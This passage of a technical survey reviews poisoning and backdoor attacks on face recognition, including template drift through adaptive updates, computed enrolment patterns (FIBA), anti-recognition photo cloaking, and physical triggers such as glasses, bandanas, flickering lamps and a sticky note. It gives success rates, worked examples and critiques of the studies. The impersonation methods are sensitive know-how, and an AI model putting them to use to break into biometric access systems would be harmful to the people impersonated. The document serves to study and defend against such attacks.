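The published results include only one trigger tested in a completely clean system, FIBA's optimised mask, which has a survival rate of 23.6% with the three networks used above. This makes it hard to tell how much the backdoor contributes to attacks with the other triggers. The table allows a rough estimate for the wave. A clean detector finds 94.2% of the faces, a clean AENet accepts 79.4% of those, and a clean MobileFaceNet matches 89.6% of pairs of different people who both carry the wave. Multiplying these rates gives 67%, compared with 71.3% after poisoning the embedding network, so the poisoning seems to add very little.

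The same estimate for IRSE50, which the wave disrupts much less, is about 16%. Poisoning that network raises survival to 35.9%, and the landmark attack raises it to 92.3%, so the misalignment clearly accounts for most of the increase.

The survival rate also counts detection and liveness only once, but the attack takes two visits, and Carl has to pass the same checks when he enrols unless enrolment skips them. If the two visits were independent, the chance that both succeed and the faces match would be about 4% for the patch on the embedding network and 89% for the landmark attack. But people can try again, and five independent attempts, each with a 19.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 67% of the time. Real attempts with the same trigger at the same door are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a limit on retries would still be sensible.

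For liveness backdoors, the survival rate measures the wrong thing, namely whether triggered spoofs of *different* people match. By that standard, the patch succeeds only 1.2% of the time. A more obvious attack is to hold up a photo of Anna with the patch on it. The embedding network is clean, so it should recognise Anna as usual, even if she didn't enrol with a trigger. The limiting step is then the liveness check, which accepts 43.3% of these spoofs. If the patch doesn't hide much of her face, the attack could succeed about 40% of the time, though Le Roux and colleagues do not report this figure.

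### Adding a photo-quality filter

Some systems also use a network to reject poor-quality photos, for example to meet official photo standards. Le Roux and colleagues placed such a filter, CR-FIQA-S, before the liveness check in the system described above, which added a fourth factor to the survival rate. They then repeated three of the attacks on the embedding network.

| Trigger | Found | Passes quality filter | Accepted as live | Strangers match | Survival with filter | Survival without |
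|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.0% | 90.3% | 59.4% | 96.6% | 51.3% | 19.8% |
| Patterned mask | 98.6% | 79.1% | 59.7% | 96.8% | 45.1% | 19.7% |
| Wave | 94.2% | 70.2% | 90.4% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 71.3% |

They take the results as a sign that quality filters are brittle against backdoors. The filter does let most triggered faces through, but the pass rates are puzzling. The liveness check accepted 20.5% of the detected faces with a patch when there was no filter, yet about 54% ($0.903 \times 0.594$) passed both checks when the filter was added. A filter can only remove faces, so the share that passes can't rise if the same liveness check judges the same pictures in the same way.

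For the wave, strangers matched in 95.3% of comparisons without the filter and 49.8% with it. This drop is just as odd, because the rate couldn't have fallen below about 93% even if the filter had removed only faces that match well.

Something else must therefore have changed between the two experiments, such as the cropping, the thresholds or the version of the poisoned network. These figures don't show that a quality filter helps against waves or makes patches more dangerous. Testing either claim would require running both experiments with identical settings.

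## Can enrolled templates and photo galleries be poisoned instead?

A face recognition system can accept the wrong person even if all its networks are clean, because its decisions also depend on the enrolled records. An impostor can gradually change a stored template, or an accomplice can enrol with a computed pattern on his face. People who want to avoid recognition can also poison records by altering their photos before a search company collects them.

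### Why templates change after enrolment

As Anna ages, changes her hair or starts wearing glasses, her new embeddings move away from the template stored when she enrolled, and the system rejects her more often. Some systems therefore *update* the template with recent samples. In a supervised update, the user first proves her identity in another way. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Windows Hello, which asks for a PIN or password. An unsupervised update needs no action from the user. They report that Apple's Face ID could, at the time, add a new sample after any successful match if the image quality was good enough.

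With unsupervised updating, the system adds every photo it accepts to the user's template. If it accepts a photo of somebody else, the template then matches that person slightly better. In *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (2012), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues used this effect to attack a simple face verification system. They pointed out that an attacker could either impersonate a particular user or lock that user out.

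*LOPA* applies the idea to fingerprint systems that update themselves. It makes small linear changes to the ridge details in the victim's template and submits the results as new samples, which suggests that the attacker must already have the template. According to *Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the attack reduced "authentication performance" by 42.86%, but that figure is hard to interpret unless we know which error rate it describes.

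### How a template drifts towards an impostor

Suppose each face embedding is just two numbers, and Anna's phone accepts any photo whose embedding is within a distance of 1 from the average of her stored samples. She enrols with ten photos whose embeddings average (0, 0). Ben's embedding is (1.2, 0.9), which is 1.5 away from that average, so the phone rejects him.

Ben then puts on glasses with a printed pattern that moves his embedding to (0.8, 0.6), at the limit. The phone accepts the photo and adds it to the template, which moves the average slightly towards him. He makes new glasses that move his embedding to the new limit, and repeats the process.

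| Poisoned samples so far | Ben's latest embedding with glasses | New average | Distance from Ben's bare face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.07, 0.05) | 1.41 |
| 3 | (0.94, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.15) | 1.25 |
| 5 | (1.06, 0.79) | (0.31, 0.23) | 1.11 |
| 7 | (1.16, 0.87) | (0.41, 0.31) | 0.99 |

After seven samples, the phone accepts Ben without glasses. Anna's typical photo is only 0.51 from the new average, so the phone still accepts her, and she has no reason to enrol again.

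With $n$ stored samples and an acceptance distance of $\tau$, the furthest that $k$ poisoned samples can move the average is

$$\tau\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+k}\right)$$

A new template is therefore the easiest to poison. If Anna's phone had already added 100 good photos of her, Ben would need about 70 poisoned samples instead of seven. A stricter rule for updates also makes poisoning harder. If the phone unlocked at a distance of 1 but stored only photos within 0.5, he would need 19 samples instead of seven.

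Other systems compare a new photo with the nearest stored sample instead of the average. Ben would then need only one poisoned sample, because (0.8, 0.6) is just 0.5 from his bare face.

### How often it worked

Lovisotto and colleagues tested this attack with patterned glasses. Their attacker has at least one photo of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but can't feed image files into the system or see the stored template. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the embedding network, the matching rule and the update threshold.

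The attacker first computes a glasses pattern that barely changes his own embedding. He then alters the pattern in small steps that move his embedding towards that of the victim's photo, saving each version as an intermediate sample. To judge which version the system will accept, he rehearses the attack on other people's photos. Rehearsing with only ten pairs of people was enough for the system to accept at least 79% of the glasses chosen this way.

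The experiment used 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten enrolled photos per victim. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photos *without* glasses. The table gives success rates for FaceNet after one, three and ten attempts, counting attempts that the system rejected.

| Matching rule | All samples count equally | Recent samples count more |
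|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 1%, 9%, 77% | 6%, 55%, 95% |
| Distance from the nearest sample | 40%, 93%, 95% | 86%, 97%, 97% |
| Learned boundary (one-class support vector machine) | 6%, 35%, 81% | 10%, 49%, 73% |

Across the three networks tested, the attack's success rate after ten attempts ranged from 71% to 100%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 70%. The differences between the rules match the two-dimensional example. The attack often defeats the nearest-sample rule in a single attempt, while the average shifts more slowly. Giving recent samples more weight speeds up the early stages of the attack, so a system that adapts quickly to a colleague's new beard or glasses would also adapt quickly to an impostor.

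The victims' false rejection rate hardly increased. In earlier work by Biggio's group, it rose above 40% after five poisoned samples, largely because that system started with fewer samples and discarded old ones. A victim would soon notice so many rejections and enrol again.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a phone. The researchers set the thresholds at the equal error rate, 0.9–3.0%, which allows far more false matches than the 1 in 10,000 that NIST suggested for phones. A stricter threshold would make the first pair of glasses harder to design and limit the attacker to smaller steps.

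In the black-box version, the attacker designs the glasses on a different network from the one he attacks. The success rate after ten attempts then fell to between 5% and 30%, with an average of about 14%. Most failures happened because no version of the glasses got the attacker accepted. Even these figures assume that the attacker can rehearse on the target system, perhaps by buying the same model of phone.

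### How realistic were the glasses?

Lovisotto and colleagues accounted for several physical constraints. Their method favours colours that a printer can reproduce and smooth patterns that a camera can record. It also looks for one pattern that works across many photos of the attacker, whose pose and lighting will vary. But software drew the glasses onto existing photos, so the results are evidence about a digital trigger. They do not report printing a pair, and they did not run a liveness check on the pictures.

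The algorithm also designs the glasses on a set of photos and counts acceptances on the same set, whereas a real camera would take a new photo every time. The paper acknowledges that this attack requires finer control than ordinary impersonation, because the embedding must be at a particular distance from the template rather than just close to the victim.

The glasses must also get Ben accepted as Anna before any poisoning can start, so poisoning doesn't give him the first break-in. It lets him return later with a bare face, which is useful mainly if he wants access for months rather than a single visit.

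*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) weakens the assumption that the attacker can't know the template. It describes a way to reconstruct a template from accept and reject decisions alone, even when cryptography protects the stored copy. In the paper's experiments, using a model of what faces usually look like reduced the number of queries by more than 80%. With the reconstructed template, a poisoning attacker could calculate the acceptance limit instead of estimating it from other people's data. The method seems better suited to an online service that allows many queries than to a phone that requires a passcode after five failures.

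### Detecting a steady drift

An attacker has to keep pushing the template in the same direction, whereas ordinary photos vary in different ways. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector on this difference. For each new sample $x_i$, it calculates the direction from the sample to the centre of the template, $\Delta_i = c - x_i$, and then compares consecutive directions:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1} = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

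In the example, all of Ben's samples lie in the same direction from Anna's average, so the result is 1. Two ordinary photos of Anna at (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3) would give about −0.26. If the result is too high, the system removes the suspicious samples and restores the earlier template.

But some legitimate changes also have a consistent direction. If Anna starts wearing sunglasses, every new photo differs from her template in a similar way. An earlier defence, which rejected updates that moved the template outside a fixed region, would have blocked many such changes. The researchers therefore tested their detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by the feature that the photos shared. The table shows the equal error rate, where the share of malicious pairs that the detector misses equals the share of legitimate pairs that it wrongly flags.

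| Legitimate change | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

A false alarm does less harm here than at login, because the phone has already unlocked for Anna and she loses only an update. But false alarms most affect people whose appearance has changed in a lasting way, and they are the ones who need updates. At a false-alarm rate of 7.7%, a phone that added one sample a day would wrongly flag about 28 updates a year.

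The paper also reports that the detector had caught over 99% of attacks by the time of the second poisoned sample. At that point, the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's bare-faced photos. The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because two samples form only one pair and the detector should miss several per cent of malicious pairs. Early pairs may be easier to recognise than later ones.

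A more serious uncertainty is that the malicious sequences contained only malicious samples. Anna would normally unlock her phone many times between Ben's visits, so his samples would rarely be consecutive. Her photos would slow the drift of an average, but they could hide its direction from a detector that compares neighbouring updates. Comparing each update with several earlier ones might help, at the risk of more false alarms.

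### FIBA: enrolling with a computed pattern

A system that never updates its templates can still store a poisoned one at enrolment. An insider can plant one using FIBA, a computed pattern from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*. A clean network will match any two people who wear this pattern.

The attack exploits the way clean networks distinguish people. When the researchers covered the eyes and nose in photos of strangers, the embeddings became much more alike. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. FIBA covers the eye region with a pattern $p$ chosen to maximise

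$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(f(x_i \oplus p),\, f(x_v \oplus p)\big)$$

where $f$ is the embedding network, $S$ is cosine similarity, $x_v$ is the insider's photo and the $x_i$ are photos of other people. The sign $\oplus$ means placing the pattern on the face. Further terms in the calculation smooth the colours and soften the edges, and random changes in position, colour and sharpness prepare the pattern for a real camera.

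The pattern appears on both faces, so it only has to dominate both embeddings. An ordinary adversarial patch has to make the attacker resemble the insider's uncovered face, which is harder. The difference matters when the attacker doesn't know the target network. When patterns were computed on MobileFace and tested on another network, ShuffleNetV1, FIBA succeeded in 99.96% of comparisons on one photo collection, while the ordinary patch succeeded in 32.8%. On a collection with large age differences, the figures were 97.8% and 0.2%.

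The researchers also tested five commercial face-matching services. In the physical test, five volunteers enrolled while wearing printed patterns and five others tried to match them, making 25 pairs.

| Service | Pattern edited into files | Printed pattern on both people |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 8 of 25 |
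| Huawei | 18.6% | 2 of 25 |

With ArcSoft, the success rate stayed above 95% under different lighting and above 85% when the camera angle changed by up to 20 degrees in either direction. Huawei's low rate shows that products differ greatly, but the researchers could only guess that its network or some hidden detection step caused it.

They then ran a live-capture test on three door-entry devices with liveness checks, made by SenseTime, Hikvision and MoreDian. Five people again tried to match five insiders, with up to three chances to adjust the pattern. The attackers succeeded in 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 cases. (The paper gives the 13 as 42%, but it should be 52%.) When they also wore ordinary face masks, which the devices claimed to support, they succeeded in all 25 cases on every device. The masks hid most of the rest of each attacker's face, so the pattern determined the match.

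Five attackers are too few to estimate a general success rate. But the perfect score is unlikely to come just from devices confusing people in masks, because each insider had a different pattern and an attack succeeded only if the device identified the right insider.

The liveness check is also the main reason FIBA's survival rate was only 23.6% in the complete system tested by Le Roux and colleagues. The detector found 97.6% of the patterned faces and the embedding network matched 97.1% of the remaining pairs, but the liveness check accepted only 24.9% of the faces it checked. With three other embedding networks, the survival rate was 21.9–23.1%. Le Roux and colleagues added the pattern to image files and allowed one attempt, while the volunteers at the devices had up to three, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

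Retraining the recognition network proved less promising. FIBA tried training one to separate faces that shared the same small disturbance. The similarity between these faces fell at first, but ordinary accuracy then collapsed, so the network could no longer tell faces apart or stop impostors. FIBA's advice to vendors includes checking for patches at enrolment and asking users to take off face masks.

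### Altering photos to avoid recognition

Some people poison photo galleries to avoid being identified. Companies collect named photos from the web and build galleries that police or private customers can search with a new picture. Fawkes and LowKey are free tools that slightly alter a person's photos before she posts them, so that a search with an ordinary picture of her fails. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

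Both tools compute a faint change $\delta$ that moves the embedding of a photo $x$ a long way:

$$f(x+\delta) \text{ far from } f(x), \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ small enough to be hard to see}$$

If Anna posts only altered photos of herself, a gallery built from them stores embeddings under her name that don't match her real face. When a street camera later photographs her, the nearest embedding in the gallery belongs to somebody else. This is clean-label poisoning but not a backdoor, because it needs no trigger.

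The tools can't see the company's network, so they compute the change on known networks and rely on it working on others. As *Ulixes* (2020) describes it, LowKey uses several networks and blurred copies of the photo to make the change more robust, and measures how visible the change is to people. *LowKey* (2021) criticises the original tests of Fawkes for using galleries of only 50 images with commercial services, and for being designed as if companies train a network on each person's photos, when a search system normally just compares embeddings. It also disputes that the changes Fawkes makes are invisible.

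Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this protection can't last. Anna has to choose an alteration when she posts a photo, and she can't change it after a company has copied the file. The company can try again with its copy whenever a better network appears.

They tested the argument on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities, protecting one person at a time and averaging the results over 20 people. With a standard network called WebFace, searches for protected people failed 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then ran other people's photos through the tools and trained the network to give the original and altered versions similar embeddings. After that, searches for protected people failed no more often than searches for anyone else. A separate detector recognised altered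 photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a company could also discard them and keep any unaltered ones.

A company might not even need to study the tools to defeat them. An updated version of Fawkes caused every search to fail on the network it was designed to fool, but was ineffective against MagFace, a newer network. LowKey defeated MagFace, but not a general-purpose image model, OpenAI's CLIP, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

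These dates support the claim about *future* networks less well than the paper suggests. MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey. The comparison shows that the tools fail on some networks they weren't designed for, including ones that already existed. A test on ordinary image recognition gives better evidence about the effect of time. Alterations designed against leading 2015 networks fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

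Updating the tool doesn't recover lost protection. When half of a person's photos carried the original Fawkes alteration and half the updated one, searches on the network that the update was built to defeat failed only 6% of the time. Even a single unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection. This is because of the nearest-sample rule. One sample close to a face is enough for a match, which helped Ben get into Anna's phone but hurts someone who has to prevent every match. Most adults already have unaltered photos online, and a company could use only pictures posted before the tools existed.

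The adapted CLIP was more robust but recognised ordinary faces less well, which might make companies hesitate to adopt such a network. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a company could avoid this loss of accuracy by running its most accurate network first and using the robust one only for uncertain matches. This kept accuracy at least as high as MagFace's, and fewer than 2% of ordinary photos went through both networks.

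The tests used tidy collections in which only one person was protected, so a real search company would have a harder task. The tools may still defeat a company that uses an old network and never adapts it, but users can't check which network a company uses. Altering each user's photos in a secret, random way might stop companies from training their networks to resist the alterations. The researchers say that how to design such a tool is an open problem, and they expect that even this would eventually fail against newer networks. They conclude that people who want to stay out of these galleries need legal restrictions on face recognition.

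## Do triggers work when a real person wears or holds them?

FIBA's printed patterns fooled some commercial services almost every time and others hardly at all. Tests of real objects on backdoored networks have had equally uneven results, starting with the glasses that Chen and colleagues used.

### Five people in two pairs of glasses

Chen and colleagues took 50 photos of five friends, each posing at five angles in black sunglasses and five in red-framed reading glasses.

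To find out whether the backdoor would work for someone new, the researchers tested one person at a time and trained the network on the other four. The poisoned data contained 20 photos of those four people wearing the glasses, plus up to 180 pictures into which software had faintly blended the same glasses. An attempt counted as a success only if the network named the target with confidence above 85%.

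With the sunglasses, two of the five people passed as the target in every photo after the researchers had added 40 poisoned samples. The other three never reached 100%, even with 200 samples. The reading glasses worked less well. After 80 samples, everybody had a success rate of at least 20%, which is only one of the five photos taken of each person. Chen and colleagues consider this a severe threat because it means everyone has at least one angle that works.

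The results also depended on the network and on how the poisoned pictures were prepared. The attack needed fewer samples when the software drew the glasses opaque instead of faint. One person in the reading glasses then reached 80% on the VGG-Face network after 40 samples, while 200 samples gave only 40% on the DeepID network.

### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger test with seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos (an outline and a filled-in one), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Their 3,205 photos were all taken with the same model of phone. Of these, 535 show a volunteer without an object and 2,670 show a volunteer with one.

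They took three networks pretrained on large face collections and retrained the last two layers of each to recognise the ten volunteers. For each object, they made every volunteer the target in turn and averaged the results. The table gives the attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 25%, with accuracy on ordinary photos in brackets. Clean networks were 99–100% accurate.

| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
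|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Leaving out the earrings, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with every object on every network, except with white tape on DenseNet. The sunglasses had a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy, but with the dots or tattoos, DenseNet and ResNet50 misidentified 7–10% of ordinary photos. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect as negligible overall, but a company using face recognition to control its doors would notice if the system regularly mistook one employee for another.

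These success rates are much higher than those for Chen and colleagues' reading glasses, and the design of the test may be one reason. Wenger and colleagues put a random selection of the photos of each object into the training data and tested the network on the rest. The same ten people therefore appear in both sets, and the training data probably included photos of each of them wearing the object, labelled as the target. Chen and colleagues tested only people who did not appear in the training data wearing the glasses. On the other hand, Wenger and colleagues' network was also trained to identify the wearers correctly, so the object had to override that training.

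In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection to an earlier version of the study. They say the volunteers faced the camera at a suitable distance, and that the test photos closely resembled the poisoned training photos.

Wenger and colleagues partly answered this with a small video experiment. They used a different phone to film participants wearing the bandana in a place that didn't appear in the training photos. Software cropped the faces from the video, and the network identified 95% of them as the target. The researchers don't say how many people they filmed. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so even hundreds of frames could amount to only a few independent attempts.

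They also tested a weaker attacker, who can poison photos of only some of the people in the training data. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures, poisoned only the volunteers' photos, and made a public figure the target. The sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still succeeded 97–100% of the time, the dots 85% and the white tape 68%. In tests with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time, so adding more people to a classifier gives little protection against the larger objects.

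### Why earrings work badly

The tattoos are about as small as the earrings, so size is an unlikely explanation. Wenger and colleagues suspected the earrings' position instead, and made heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. The maps showed that even a network trained on the earrings relied mostly on the middle of the face.

They then moved the objects. They used editing software to place the earrings in the middle of the face, and put the sunglasses and bandana at the neck. After retraining the networks for each position, they got these success rates, again with ordinary accuracy in brackets:

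| Network | Object | On the face | Off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Earrings | 99% (100%) | 69% (91%) |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98% (100%) | 72% (93%) |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99% (100%) | 81% (90%) |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98% (85%) | 58% (88%) |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99% (100%) | 88% (66%) |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 73% (78%) |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100% (93%) | 86% (63%) |
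| DenseNet | Bandana | 98% (94%) | 95% (64%) |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95% (98%) | 100% (82%) |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they aren't on the face. The VGG16 results fit this reasonably well. On the other two networks, a bandana or sunglasses worn at the neck often still worked as a trigger, but the network became much worse at recognising ordinary faces.

Their explanation for the lost accuracy also casts doubt on the high success rates. A network that makes little use of the neck area fits the falsely labelled photos by linking the target's name to the facial features of the people in them. It then misidentifies those people as the target even when they wear nothing unusual. Part of DenseNet's 95% success rate with the bandana may therefore be due to the wearers' faces rather than the bandana.

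Many systems crop the picture to the face before passing it to the embedding network, so an object beside the face would have no effect on that network. It could still trigger a backdoored detector, which searches the whole picture.

### Poor pictures and software-drawn objects

Wenger and colleagues used software to add blur, heavy compression and sensor noise to the test photos, imitating common camera problems. The sunglasses and bandana still worked as triggers even when the damage noticeably reduced ordinary recognition accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, the attack and ordinary recognition both got worse. An operator therefore can't rely on a poor camera to stop the attack, because a camera poor enough to do that would also stop staff from getting in. But the researchers applied these effects to photos that were already well lit and in focus. A dark corridor might cause both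 blur and noise, and also change the object's colour.

Photographing people wearing the trigger is the most laborious part of preparing the attack. Wenger and colleagues tested a shortcut for the sunglasses and the bandana. They photographed each object against a blank background, cut it out with software and pasted it onto ordinary face photos. People wearing the real object activated the resulting backdoor about as often as edited pictures did.

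Chen and colleagues had found they needed real photos as well as edited ones. They also used a picture of the real glasses, but blended it in faintly. Their test was harder in other ways too, with unfamiliar wearers, a confidence threshold and a much smaller proportion of poisoned photos. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear when edited photos are enough.

### Hats that activate a bandana backdoor

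Real objects can activate a backdoor by accident because other people own similar ones, a weakness that computed patterns usually lack. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including scarves, masks, headbands and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often. A face-recognition door with this backdoor might therefore identify many staff wearing hats as the same senior employee.

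The sunglasses trigger had fewer false activations, about 20% on average across the 26 accessories. Of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one ever activated the backdoor. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photos, so the network had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

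This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found no false activations with other glasses. Their training data came from videos of 1,283 people, many of whom presumably wore glasses. An attacker can get the same effect on purpose by adding correctly labelled training photos of people wearing similar objects. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the false activations but didn't eliminate them.

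### Stripes made by a flickering lamp

The faint wave was one of the most successful triggers in edited pictures, but an attacker can't wear it like a pair of glasses. The closest physical test so far, *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used light and relied on the fact that phone cameras record a picture line by line. If a lamp switches on and off a few hundred times a second, the camera records some lines while the lamp is on and others while it is off, which leaves stripes across the face. People see steady light because the human eye can't follow flicker above about 70 times a second.

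In this scenario, the attacker installs the lamp where the victim will enrol. The system then enrols Anna's own photo with stripes on it, without her noticing, and Ben later stands under the same kind of light to pass as her. The attack requires no insider. The physical tests used a recogniser with no backdoor, and the stripes were in the enrolled record, as with FIBA's pattern.

Five people took part, making ten pairs. The lamp was about half a metre from the phone, and each person had up to three attempts. Depending on the phone and the type of stripes, the attack succeeded with one to four of the ten pairs. In simulations, coloured stripes succeeded in 82–88% of comparisons. Under normal light, the system never confused two people, and it always recognised victims who had enrolled under the lamp.

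The paper gives several possible reasons for the gap. The researchers had chosen the flicker using archive photos, real sensors add noise, and a phone with automatic exposure may record different stripes each time. Moving the lamp away also weakened the attack. With one of the phones, it succeeded on two pairs (20%) at one metre and none at 1.5 metres, but these numbers are too small to show much beyond the direction of the effect. A brighter lamp might extend the range.

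### Training the network for bad conditions

An attacker can prepare the network for changes in how the trigger looks when a real person wears or holds it. In each round of training, Xue and colleagues gave every poisoned photo a 50% chance of being altered in size, viewing angle, rotation, brightness and noise. This trained the network to respond in the same way to many versions of the trigger.

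The triggers were black shapes stuck to the face, including a square 6 centimetres wide, and a pair of black-framed glasses. The researchers photographed them in a simple scene, where nothing interfered with the picture, and in a complex one, where conditions such as distance, angle and light varied. The network was a closed-set classifier of 100 people, trained with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The table gives average success rates and, for the complex scene, the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

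| Trigger | Simple, ordinary training | Simple, altered photos | Complex, ordinary training | Complex, altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% (0–30%) | 75% (65–85%) |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% (0–35%) | 82% (60–95%) |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% (0–20%) | 79% (70–90%) |

With ordinary training, the backdoors worked at least 87% of the time in the simple scene but almost never in the complex one. Any test under good conditions may therefore overstate how well a backdoor works in harder ones. Altering the poisoned photos restored most of the lost success rate.

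However, the attack may be less practical than the low poisoning rate suggests. The attacker makes new alterations to the photos in every training round, which requires control of the training software. Someone who can only supply data might add several altered copies of each photo instead, but Xue and colleagues don't report trying this. They took 20 photos for each setting and repeated the attack with five different targets, so the ranges show how much the choice of target matters. They don't give the number of people who wore the triggers, or the distances and light levels in the complex scene, so it is impossible to tell which change weakened the attack.

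### Printed patterns in front of a complete system

All the backdoored networks above were closed-set classifiers that received photos directly. Le Roux and colleagues instead put real triggers in front of a webcam connected to a complete open-set system, including a liveness check.

Le Roux and colleagues first printed the triggers for their two detector backdoors on white paper. The false-face attack, in which the detector mistakes the pattern for a face, had a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The rate in the edited pictures was lower, at most 43% with an opaque patch and 84% with a wave. They don't explain the difference or report the number of participants or attempts. Good conditions may have raised the rate for the printed patterns. The person holding the sheet probably matters little, because the system compares two pictures of the same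 print. A guard would notice somebody holding a printed pattern up to the camera, so the attack suits an unattended door.

The landmark attack, which makes the detector misplace the eyes and mouth, was less reliable. Its survival rate had reached 93.4% in edited pictures with a wave in one system, but in front of the webcam the detector kept switching between correct and false positions. The researchers didn't calculate a survival rate for the webcam test because the attack was too unwieldy. The attack might still work against a system that examines many frames a second and accepts any match, since a few misaligned frames might be enough.

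### The sticky note

For the embedding network, Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note, which anyone could carry into an office. They photographed the note 20 times at different angles, cut it out of the photos and pasted it into training photos with simulated variations, much as Xue and colleagues had done. They then photographed the ten volunteers with the real note nine times over two days, which gave more than 50 pairs of faces per day.

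The survival rate fell from about 70% within a day to about 20% across days. The note also failed when a hand covered two or more of its sides, when somebody drew on it in certain ways, or when squeezing it made the light on its surface uneven. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the backdoor needs clean edges and a large beige area. An attacker could practise holding the note properly, but would find it harder to control the light at the door.

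Lighting is a plausible cause of the drop between days, though the numbers suggest that something else is going on too. Suppose that the note works in a share $a$ of the first day's pictures and a share $b$ of the second day's, and that two pictures match whenever it works in both. With equal numbers of pairs on each day, the match rates would be

$$\text{same day} = \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}, \qquad \text{different days} = ab$$

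If the same-day rate is 70%, the rate across days can't be lower than about 63%. It would be that low if the note worked in every picture on one day and in 63% of them on the other. The liveness check doesn't explain the much lower rate of 20% if the comparisons across days used the same pictures, because those pictures would pass the check just as often.

The note may move faces to a different part of the embedding space when the light changes. Alternatively, some same-day matches may come from shared lighting, or from the note hiding part of the face, rather than from the backdoor. Testing the same people with the note on a clean network would help distinguish these explanations, but Le Roux and colleagues don't report such a test.

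### How precise is 70%?

Chance could also account for part of the difference. If 35 of 50 independent attempts succeed, the observed rate is $\hat p = 0.7$. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, estimates the range in which the true rate probably lies:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, and $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. For 35 successes in 50 attempts, the interval runs from 56% to 81%. For 10 successes in 50, which matches the rate across days, it runs from 11% to 33%.

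The true uncertainty is larger because the pairs aren't independent. Ten people can form only 45 different pairs, so some pairs must appear more than once. Each person also belongs to nine different pairs, so if one person holds the note badly and never gets a match, the success rate falls by up to 20 percentage points.

A more cautious analysis could treat the test as ten independent observations, one for each person, which widens the intervals to 40–89% for the same day and 6–51% for different days. The overlap between these intervals doesn't rule out a real drop. The same people took part on both days, so differences between people can't easily explain the drop.

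The 20% figure describes a single change of conditions between two days, and no formula can correct for having so few. On a third day, the note might have worked much better if the light had resembled the first day's, or it might not have worked at all.

### Distance, lighting, cameras and time

The table compares the tests in this section.

| Study | Level of evidence | People | Sessions | Recogniser | Liveness check |
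|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, glasses | Photographed trigger | 5 | Not stated | Closed-set classifier | No |
| Wenger and colleagues, seven objects | Photographed trigger | 10 | Number not stated, indoors and outdoors | Closed-set classifier | No |
| Wenger and colleagues, bandana on video | Photographed trigger, from video | Not stated | New setting | Closed-set classifier | No |
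| *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, flickering lamp | Photographed trigger, with enrolment and matching | 5 | Not stated | Open-set, clean network | None described |
| Xue and colleagues, shapes and glasses | Photographed trigger | Not stated | Number not stated, two kinds of scene | Closed-set classifier | No |
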